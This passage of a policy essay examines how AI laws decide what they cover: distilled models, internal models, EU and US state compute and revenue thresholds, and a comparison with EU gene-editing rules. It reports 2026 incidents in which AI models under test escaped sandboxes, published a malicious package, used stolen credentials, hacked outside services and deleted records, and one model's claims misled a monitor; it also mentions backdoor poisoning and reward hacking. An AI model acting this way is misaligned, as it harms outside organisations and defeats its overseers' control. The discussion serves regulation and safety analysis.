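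A more sensible rule would require new tests whenever somebody releases a tuned version of a highly capable model, however much compute the tuning used. Colorado's rule on material updates is partly similar, since it depends on changed outputs and covers changes to parameters. But it covers only effects that are relevant to the intended use and that the developer knew, or had reason to know, were likely. The code models' failures appeared in conversations about other subjects, where a developer was least likely to look.

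### What distillation leaves out of the count

Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, whereas distillation can start from nothing except a stronger model's answers. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. Where they can see the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next token, they train the student to match those probabilities. For each token the training program adds a penalty:

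−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ

Here qᵢ is the teacher's probability for option i and pᵢ is the student's. The penalty is lowest when the two agree. The teacher's probabilities give the student more information than ordinary text, because it learns which other words would have been reasonable and how reasonable they were. An outsider usually sees only the teacher's finished replies, and trains the student on those as if people had written them.

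Suppose a company wants a student with 10 billion parameters. The teacher has 400 billion parameters, took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and writes 10^12 tokens of practice text for the student:

| Computation | FLOP | Counted toward the EU's 10^25 line? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Teacher writes the practice text | 8 × 10^23 | Yes, unless the text is public |
| Training the student | 6 × 10^22 | Yes |
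| Total counted | 8.6 × 10^23 | |

The student's total is less than a tenth of the European threshold for systemic risk. It is also below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models, because only the 6 × 10^22 that directly adjusted its parameters counts there. If the Commission included the teacher's training, the total would be about 5.1 × 10^25. The Commission excludes the teacher's training but includes that of a merged model's parents, even though distilled and merged models both get their abilities from earlier training runs.

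One argument for excluding the teacher's compute is that a student with 10 billion parameters won't match everything a teacher with 400 billion can do, so counting the teacher's whole total would overstate the student's abilities. Another is that large parts of the internet now contain text written by AI models. If every teacher counted, a developer that had trained on web pages might have to add up the compute of dozens of models it had never used on purpose. A capability test avoids the problem, and the Commission can still designate a strong student as a systemic-risk model based on its benchmark results, but only if somebody notices the student first.

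The result may also depend on who does the distilling. The Commission counts later development by the original provider as part of the same model and mentions distillation as one of the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to draw. If a developer distils its own systemic-risk model, the student could therefore inherit the classification, while an unrelated company with the same student would start a new count.

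New York's legislators tried to close this gap and then reopened it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one produced by distilling such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. At the same chip prices, generating the practice text and training the student in the example would cost about $1.2 million. The act counted only the final training run, about $83,000, so the student would have fallen far below the $5 million floor.

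The clause was also narrower than it looked, because the act's duties applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A newcomer that spent $6 million distilling somebody else's model would have made a frontier model without becoming a large developer. In practice, the clause would mostly have covered big companies distilling their own models.

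The legislature later removed the clause. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the legislature agreed to amend it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amended act has neither the distillation clause nor the dollar thresholds for compute. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) adopts California's cumulative count almost word for word, so from January 1, 2027 New York's law will be as unclear as California's about companies that tune other people's models.

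Neither state explicitly counts a teacher's compute toward the student's total. Distillation does not change the teacher's weights, so the argument that it is a "material modification" of the teacher is weak. Curl suggests that California may need to include the teacher's compute, since a developer could otherwise train a large model and release only a smaller one distilled from it. That developer would still have trained a frontier model and would owe duties for it, so this route is less useful than it sounds. The gap is wider when the student's developer did not train the teacher.

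American officials have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms when the aim is a competing model. The American complaint is mainly about competition and security, while a safety regulator would be concerned about whether a student model has dangerous abilities that its own training compute would not suggest. To count the teacher's compute, the regulator would have to find out which model the student learned from. The student's developer is the most likely to know, but it has a strong reason not to tell if it broke another company's terms in training the student.

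## Duties that begin at training, at internal use or at release

A company that trains a large teacher model can sell the student models and keep the teacher for its own staff. The teacher is then an internal model, the sixth case. Whether the law covers the teacher depends on when a duty begins and on how large or capable the model is.

Suppose the developer runs 100,000 of the chips from the earlier compute examples for 90 days at 40% utilisation, which costs about $430 million. The run passes 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold for systemic risk, on the third day. It passes 10^26, the American threshold, after about a month, and ends at about 3.1 × 10^26. Staff then start using the model to write code and do research, and nobody outside the company ever gets access.

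### Placing a model on the European market

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. A company makes a model available when it supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing, so a free chatbot counts. These definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended act.

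AI systems can also come under the act through "putting into service". This covers supplying a system to a deployer for first use, and a company's own use of a system in the EU for its intended purpose. The definition applies only to systems, so using a model in-house does not by itself trigger the duties on general-purpose models.

The July amendments did not change two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The internal model probably doesn't qualify, since its developer's staff also use it to write code. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. This exemption matters more because the internal model never reaches the market, so its developer isn't a "provider" of it.

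Whether a developer must notify the European Commission about a model depends on its plans for that model. The two-week deadline can start when the developer learns that it will cross the 10^25 threshold, so a developer that has booked 100,000 chips for 90 days may have to notify before training begins. For a model bound for Europe, this is the earliest duty in any of the laws on large models. But the Commission describes the duty as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so the same training run requires no notification if the developer intends to keep the model in-house.

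A provider that does plan to sell its model could argue that, under the exemption in Article 2(8), it has no duties until release. The Commission disagrees and applies the systemic-risk duties as soon as the model crosses the threshold. The Commission has the better argument, because the act requires notice that a model *will* cross the threshold, which would make little sense if nothing in the act applied before release. But the Commission's guidance is not binding, and the general wording of the exemption favours the provider.

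In the Commission's reading, a company also places a model on the market if its own internal use of the model is essential to something it sells or offers to outsiders, or affects the rights of people in the EU. Using the internal model to screen applicants for jobs in Dublin would therefore count. The screening software would also be a high-risk system that the company had put into service for its own use. The AI Office would probably supervise the software. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the July amendments gave the office exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

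It is harder to say when an internal process is "essential". If engineers use the internal model to write code for a chatbot sold in Europe, the company can argue that they would have done the work without it, only more slowly. That argument will get weaker as engineers come to rely on such models. It is already weak if the company trains the smaller models it sells on the internal model's outputs, since those products would be different without it.

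The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does not change this result, because it is a voluntary way for providers to show they meet the act's duties, and a company whose model stays off the market has no such duties.

### A compute line and a revenue line

American state law can apply to the internal model much earlier. *California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines "frontier developer" to include someone who has only "initiated the training of" a model and intends to take it past 10^26 operations. The definition doesn't mention a sale, so the developer in the example comes under the law on the first day of the run, a month before the total passes the threshold. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have nearly the same definition.

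All three laws then draw a second line at $500 million in yearly revenue, counting affiliates, above which a company is a "large frontier developer". The compute line selects the developers, and the revenue line determines which of them have the heavier duties:

| Stage | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers must also |
|---|---|---|
| Training begins | Report critical safety incidents; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers (California and Illinois) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; file a disclosure statement (New York and Illinois) |
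| Staff use the model | Nothing further | Send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
| Release | Publish a short transparency report | Summarise in that report the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |

These laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

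The main duty for a model that stays in-house is to publish a framework. A large developer must describe how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights from theft, and decides whether to use a model "extensively internally". It must also cover the risks of internal use, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". California's legislators set no standard for these policies, but they required the company to comply with whatever it publishes. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

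California requires the summaries on internal use every three months, unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. In New York and Illinois, the state must agree to the schedule. The summaries are exempt from public records laws, so officials may learn about risks from the internal model but the public will not. The public would normally learn about a model from its transparency report, which is due only when a company deploys the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count.

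The three laws differ more in their dates and deadlines:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First duties apply | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Report of an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
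| Disclosure statement | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |

New York's disclosure statement works almost like a registration requirement for training. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended this year, no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. The statement covers the company's owners, offices and contacts but need not describe the model. Registration has opened, and on November 17 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. One that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million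 the first time and up to $3 million after that, which is small next to a $430 million training run.

Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the yearly audit its most significant difference from the other two. Audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed in May, the duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted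 documents and reports whether the company has substantially complied. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

An auditor of this kind checks whether the company follows its own framework and the statute, and does not have to test any model. But the duty falls on the developer and applies even before a release, so the audit would cover a large developer's internal model.

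The revenue threshold creates a more serious gap. Suppose the developer in the example is a start-up that paid for its chips with investors' money and sells nothing. Investment isn't revenue, and an investor's own revenue counts only if the investor controls the company or the two have a common owner. The start-up would have only the duties that apply to every frontier developer, so it would not need a framework, an audit, a disclosure statement or summaries on internal use. It would also not have to publish a transparency report, because it releases nothing.

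California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A company that spends $430 million on one training run is not behind the frontier. Revenue is a reasonable guide to how many people a company's products reach, but the dangers of an internal model come from theft, misuse by staff or loss of control, which can all happen without customers.

The case for a revenue threshold will still get stronger as more models pass the compute threshold. Only a handful of models are above 10^26 operations now, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Many of their developers will probably be modest-sized companies by then. A threshold based on total compute spending, like the one New York dropped, would also spare most of them, without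 exempting a rich company that has no sales.

Crowell & Moring also points out that these laws apply to developers based elsewhere if users in the three states can access their models, which includes nearly every major developer. User access doesn't bring the internal model under these laws, because it has no outside users. New York's act applies only to frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state. A company that trained its internal model in Texas and used it only there would have no duties under the act for that model, even if it sold other models to New Yorkers. If one employee logged in from Manhattan, the company would arguably be operating the model partly in New York.

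The definitions also leave a gap at the start of training. A frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so for the first month of the run the start-up is a frontier developer but, strictly, has no frontier model. If its half-trained model escaped in the third week, the start-up could argue that it had no frontier model to report on.

### Break-ins, pauses and a shelved model

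The risk from models before release became much less hypothetical in 2026. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests of a kind it regularly runs before release. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a testing partner's misconfiguration had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that they were on the real internet and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

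In a similar incident at OpenAI, models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access (Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)).

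California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. It very probably covered both companies but probably didn't require either to report the incidents. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the break-ins were far below that scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions.

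A weak argument for the other side comes from a later test. Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. Anthropic also found weak evidence that these statements did not match the model's internal state. But the monitor wasn't running during the incident, so the model did not evade it then.

In this instance, California's law already covered the developers while they were testing, but its list of reportable incidents did not include unauthorised access to outside systems. Legislators could keep the same trigger and add such access to the list.

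Under the Commission's reading of the act, Anthropic would already have had to report serious incidents involving a model if it meant to sell that model in Europe and training had crossed 10^25 FLOP. The act defines these incidents to include serious harm to property and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. That might count as a serious incident if the data included Europeans' personal information.

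Another of the four incidents was a real counterpart of the sixth case and involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. The model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. When Anthropic reran the test from points in the transcript, the model kept attacking in most reruns, so its stopping may have been luck. If Anthropic never planned to release the model and its staff's use of it was not essential to a product, the AI Act imposed no duties for it, even though keeping it off the market did not protect the people whose accounts it entered.

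The exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so one could argue that such tests lose its protection. But the act provides for a written plan for real-world tests, covering their purpose, participants, duration and monitoring. This suggests that legislators had deliberate trials in mind, which an accidental internet connection fits poorly.

The federal trigger would not have applied either, because Executive Order 14409 is voluntary and gives the government access only shortly before release.

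OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that. The company said the new safeguards it announced were not a direct response to the Hugging Face break-in. Fortune reports that OpenAI had judged an unreleased model called Astra to present a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy that committed it to pause development at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 1, explains that with the right tools a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The commitment to pause therefore depends on the model's capabilities, and OpenAI applied this test to itself before release.

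OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes a new process in which a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The state laws differ over these same stages, but none requires approval for internal use, so OpenAI's first review is stricter than anything in them.

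No law required either pause. California's rule that a large developer must follow its published framework comes closest, because it could make a promise to pause legally enforceable. That may depend on which document contains the promise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* relies on legal compute thresholds, while OpenAI describes its separate Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If only the *Frontier Governance Framework* counts as the company's framework under state law, the promise to pause in the Preparedness Framework remains voluntary.

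Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Duties that begin at release therefore did not apply. California would have required a transparency report only with deployment, so the company had no duty to publish the test results. If staff had used the model, the state might have received a confidential summary of the risks. In Europe, OpenAI would presumably have had to notify the Commission while it still planned to sell the model there, but it is unclear which duties remain once a company drops such a plan.

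### Waiting before the next model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November 2026 that would make some of these voluntary steps compulsory. His proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders and evaluators stationed inside the leading companies, and would let the government block a risky training run. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

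The power to block a run would apply at training, and the waiting period would apply at internal use, so both could cover a model that never leaves the company. The developer in the example finishes training on day 90. Under the proposal, its staff could not use the model to build a successor until about day 150 to 180, though they might use it for other work. Under the state laws, they could start building a successor with it on day 90, provided that the developer, if large, followed its own framework. The wait would be roughly as long as the lead that the America First Policy Institute estimated companies' undisclosed models have over public ones, which was two months.

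Anthropic argues for slowing down to give safety research time to keep up. Its pre-release testing had not led it to expect behaviour as bad as that in the four incidents. A few extra months would allow more tests and let outsiders look for problems before the model influenced its successor. The argument is weaker if the problems appear only in real use, because delaying that use would not reveal them.

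Writing the waiting period into law would be difficult. "Much stronger" compares capabilities, so the law would need a capability test or a substitute such as perplexity, and both have problems. "Helping to build" is a use trigger, which needs a clear boundary. A model that designs a new training method is clearly inside it, one that corrects a typing error in the training code is probably not, and most of what an AI company's staff do with a model falls somewhere in between. Only people inside the company can see where a particular use falls, so on-site evaluators matter more than they might seem to. OpenAI has begun a voluntary pilot of this kind with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

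Officials deciding whether to block a training run before it begins would have little to go on except its planned compute and the previous model's behaviour. They would have much better evidence partway through, when there is a model to test. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. A regulator that reviewed these documents could stop a run based on what the model had already done.

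David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. There are grounds for suspicion, since the chief executives of the leading companies have supported slowing down, and their companies already have the lawyers and safety teams the rules would require. A government that can block training can also favour the companies it knows, and a newcomer refused permission for its first large run might not survive the delay.

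The objection is less convincing against the waiting period, which would most disadvantage whichever company had the strongest model. Anthropic is one of the most likely to be in that position. A competitor a few months behind could use the time to catch up, provided that its own models did not trigger a wait. Whether they did would depend on the rule's wording. A rule for models well beyond the best on the market would slow the leaders, but one for every model much stronger than its own developer's last would slow a fast-improving challenger just as much. The companies' motives also don't affect whether the risk is real, and the evidence for it includes break-ins at organisations that had nothing to do with the tests.

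## The arguments for each trigger, and what gene-technology law shows

Amodei's plan would put duties on training runs, finished models and the companies that own them. Most people who write about AI law want it to rest mainly on one of these, or on how people use the finished system, and there is a serious case for each. Lawmakers have had much the same argument about genetically modified crops since the 1980s, and in 2026 the European Union largely changed its position.

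### The case for regulating use

Governor Newsom made this case when he vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out models for being large and expensive, whether or not anybody used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. On this view, the law should focus on the point where software harms a particular person, for example by turning down a loan or stopping a benefit. The law scholars Bryan Casey and Mark Lemley make the point about cars, in a passage that Schuett quotes in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019). They want rules against unsafe driving, which can apply equally to a computer and a tired commuter, and see no need for a rule that decides whether a partly autonomous car is a robot.

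A use rule is also fairer, because it gives the same rights to applicants whom the bank's twin scorecards rate identically. It helps developers too, since a company that is only experimenting has no duties under the rule until somebody uses the result.

The main reply is that users often can't do anything about the danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model's tendency to deceive would come from its training, and a business that rents the model has little chance of noticing it. The user may even be the victim, and a duty on users doesn't protect them from a system that blackmails them.

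They also doubt that use rules impose only a light burden. Texas's HB 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025, would have required companies to write impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on access to jobs and services. Read literally, the bill might have required a company that advertised a vacancy on social media to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court would probably have rejected so broad a reading, but a cautious company would still have had to worry about it. Better drafting can fix most of the problem. Colorado's 2026 act excludes advertising, and its duties are mostly notices and explanations.

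A harder problem is that the user usually decides whether a use falls within the law. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group at Governor Newsom's request, cites New York City's law on hiring software as a warning. That law left employers to judge for themselves whether it covered them, and the report describes "widespread null compliance". Colorado also leaves the first judgment to the business, although the attorney general's proposed presumption of influence would make this discretion harder to abuse.

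### The case for regulating the model

Suppose ten thousand firms build products on one language model, and the model has a flaw that lets an instruction hidden on a web page make it reveal private data, an attack called prompt injection. A use rule would have each firm search for a flaw it can't repair, because only the developer can retrain the model. A rule about the model puts the duty on the developer, which can fix the flaw for everyone, and leaves the firms free to use the product as they like.

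People who want such rules disagree about how to pick the models. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the usual case for using training compute, which is that it is a measurable stand-in for capability. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to develop and update a definition based on the capabilities relevant to each risk. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, creating some such category of models is one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed.

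Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a single model is the wrong thing to look at. In one example, a developer owns a powerful autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of how to make biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Neither is especially dangerous alone, but the two together might be. The same goes for dozens of small models working in parallel, each trained with little compute.

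Their second objection is that triggers based on dangerous abilities give developers a reason not to test for them. A company takes on new duties if it tests its model and finds that it deceives its overseers, but it can avoid those duties by skipping the test. This is a good objection when the developer does the testing and nothing else in the law applies. It is much weaker if another trigger, such as the EU's compute threshold, already requires the developer to test. The problem of combinations is harder to solve, because regulators can examine a handful of models but not every way of combining them.

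### The case for regulating the process

Some dangers exist before anybody outside the company has the model, as this year's break-ins during testing showed. Tests also cannot rule out rare failures. By the same arithmetic as for hacking attempts, testers who want to be 95% sure that a model does something disastrous on fewer than one request in a million need about three million tests without a failure. Even then, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could have nearly 100 disasters a day. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, an assumption that fails if the model recognises a test or misbehaves only on a rare cue.

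Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how an attacker can plant such a cue by slipping malicious text into the training data, so that the model malfunctions when a particular event occurs after release. A poisoned model might pass the same tests as a clean one, and someone who had checked the training data would have the best chance of telling them apart.

Schuett ties other risks to the training method. In reinforcement learning, a model may exploit a loophole in how success is scored, or damage things the score ignores. A legislator worried about these risks could write a rule for systems trained that way. OpenAI reasoned similarly in September when it proposed requiring safety documentation before a developer continues a large reinforcement learning run.

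Another argument is administrative. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could track large pretraining runs through the resources they used. Regulators could then roughly predict the next model's capabilities from scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its training compute and data, so governments could prepare. Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending.

The main reply is that nobody yet knows which training methods are safe. A building code can specify how to join two beams because engineers have seen many joints hold or fail, but no method of training a frontier model has a comparable record. Schuett concedes that a list of methods would cover harmless systems, such as game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the danger might come from particular forms of reinforcement learning that legislators would struggle to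 identify in advance. So the process argument is more useful for justifying duties, such as keeping records of training data and showing them to inspectors, than for deciding whom those duties should cover.

### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies at the frontier. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion last year, or plans to this year, on research and development aimed at AI models with broad abilities comparable to human thinking. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration. The proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims, so the bank's scorecards would be left to other laws.

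Their best argument is about dangers that no rule about models would cover. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own powerful models. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or managers might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to stop them. None of these involves a property of any model, yet each could matter more than a benchmark score.

They compare AI companies with banks, whose duties in the United States often depend on their size. A failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so supervisors watch the bank continuously. Similarly, the safety of a widely used AI system depends on its developer's monitoring and security long after release.

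A company trigger also avoids the question of when a modified model needs a new report, which California has left open. The developer could report at fixed intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its systems, and also between those dates if it made a major decision likely to add substantial risk.

The start-up that spent $430 million on one training run and sells nothing falls below the state laws' revenue threshold. It might also fall below a $1 billion threshold for research spending, unless it spent another $570 million on staff, data and experiments. But a legislator could set the spending threshold lower, or count only spending on compute. Either would identify the start-up as a serious developer, whereas no revenue threshold would.

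One objection is that companies would split their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking, labour and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. They admit they have no very good answer to a second objection, that a rule for the biggest spenders will miss dangerous abilities if these spread to companies well behind the frontier. The cheaply made distilled model is an example.

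California's expert group was wary of company thresholds for the same reason. It cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build highly influential models. It also warned that ordinary measures of size, such as headcount, would cover giant firms in other industries that were only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI research excludes those giant firms but still misses small firms that build influential models.

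The idea has nonetheless gained ground. According to an article in Lawfare, the US executive branch is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, a government-supervised body whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. The usual comparison is with FINRA, which plays this role for stockbrokers. The Cato Institute describes FINRA as a framework that keeps pace with its industry. Critics expect either that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would stifle the industry. The outcome would depend a good deal on who sat on its board.

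### Starting from the risk

Schuett would instead start by asking which risk a law is meant to reduce. He proposes six requirements for a legal definition: it should cover neither too much nor too little, and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. He thinks existing definitions of AI fail the first three, and he doubts that any definition could pass. He would therefore leave the term "AI" out of the clause that sets a law's scope and name the causes of the risk: how a system was made, what people use it for, and what it can do.

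He would also combine them, for example in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that developers built by supervised learning (training on labelled examples). In a revised version of the paper, he interprets the European Commission's 2021 proposal as already doing something similar, with "AI" as an "empty shell" around a list of techniques and a list of uses.

Combining conditions makes a rule narrower, which helps only if every condition is relevant to the risk. A facial recognition system trained some other way would fall outside the rule in Schuett's example, though it might misidentify the same people. Schuett is also too confident that anyone can easily tell which technique a system uses. He contrasts a recruitment tool based on "a simple statistical approach" with one based on supervised learning, but a logistic regression fitted to past hiring decisions is both.

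California's group gives similar advice in a more practical form. Legislators should start with a threshold that fits the purpose of the law, and then ask when anybody will know the relevant fact, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can check it. The group distinguishes four kinds of threshold, each familiar from older law:

| Threshold based on | Example from another field | When the fact is known in AI | Can outsiders check it? |
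|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Some workplace injury records, not required of firms with ten or fewer employees | Before training | Usually, from company records |
| The cost of development | Air pollution permits for plants that emit over 100 or 250 tons a year | Before training, by estimate | For compute, possibly, through whoever runs the data centre |
| The model | A limit of 100 parts per million of lead in children's products | After training | Yes, by repeating the tests |
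| The impact | Extra EU scrutiny of platforms with 45 million monthly users | After release | Partly; the developer of an open model may not know either |

Legislators can't expect developers to vet their training data if developers learn only after release that the law applies, but the facts available early are the least directly related to the harm. The group concludes that legislators should use compute, if at all, as an easy first filter, and that they need a way to replace compute with another measure as well as to change the threshold.

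Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, praised the group for recognising that different risks call for different criteria. They note that a law against algorithmic discrimination concerns different systems and companies from other AI laws. The AI Act, by contrast, applies one definition of an AI system to everything from credit scoring to the practices it bans outright.

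### Europe's rules on how a plant came about

The EU already had long experience with a law that depends on how something was made. Its 2001 directive on genetically modified organisms (GMOs) defines them as organisms whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or recombination. Anyone who wants to plant or sell a GMO generally needs an authorisation, with a risk assessment, labels and records that follow the product.

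Plant breeders can change a crop's genes by crossing two plants. Since the middle of the last century, they have also exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which causes many random mutations, and kept the few useful plants. Newer tools such as CRISPR change DNA at a chosen place. All of these methods except crossing are forms of mutagenesis, provided that nobody inserts foreign genes. Inserting genes from a species that could not breed with the plant is transgenesis, the technique most people associate with GMOs.

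The directive exempts mutagenesis, and a French farmers' union, the Confédération paysanne, went to court over how far the exemption goes. In *Judgment in Case C-528/16 Confédération paysanne and Others v Premier ministre* (2018), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that all organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs, and that the exemption covers only established techniques, which breeders have already applied in various ways and which have proved safe over a long period. Plants edited with newer methods therefore needed authorisation.

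Stefan Jansson, a Swedish plant scientist, was growing a gene-edited cabbage when the ruling came out. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," he told *Nature*, as quoted by the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2018). He had photographed the cabbage before and after the ruling, and wondered whether he had to dig it up.

The ruling has a logic, because decades of eating crops from irradiated seed are some evidence that the method is safe, and CRISPR had no such record in 2018. The European Commission similarly treated long use as a reason to leave regression out of the AI Act, though the argument is stronger for plants.

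But two breeders may want to change the same letter in the same gene. One irradiates thousands of seeds, finds a plant with the right mutation, and breeds out the unwanted mutations. The other uses CRISPR. The plants may end up with the same DNA, yet the first is exempt and the second needs authorisation. Inspectors cannot enforce this difference by testing the wheat, because analytical methods cannot distinguish products with identical DNA sequences, as a network of European GMO laboratories reported in 2023. Laboratories can generally detect transgenes, so the directive had been workable for the plants its drafters had in mind.

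The EU has now changed the rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), adopted on June 17, divides edited plants into two categories. A category 1 plant is one that could also have occurred naturally or come from conventional breeding, and it escapes GMO law almost entirely. To qualify through targeted mutagenesis, a plant must meet limits that anyone with its DNA sequence and its parent's can check:

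- no substitution or insertion longer than 20 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, though deletions can be any size;
- no more than three changes in any sequence that codes for a protein;
- no more than 20 changes for each copy of the genome, so a potato, with four copies, can have 80.

Plants can also qualify, under separate conditions, if their inserted DNA comes from a species that breeders could cross with them. Everything else is category 2 and stays under GMO law. Osborne Clarke describes this as a shift in focus from how plants were made to their final genetic make-up. According to the European Commission, the regulation entered into force on July 16, 2026 but applies only from July 17, 2028, so Jansson's cabbage still counts as a GMO.

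How a plant was produced still matters, even for category 1. Organic farmers may not use these plants, sellers must label the seed, and a public database will record the technique. These rules depend on honest paperwork, because laboratory tests could not show that a breeder had sold edited seed as conventional.

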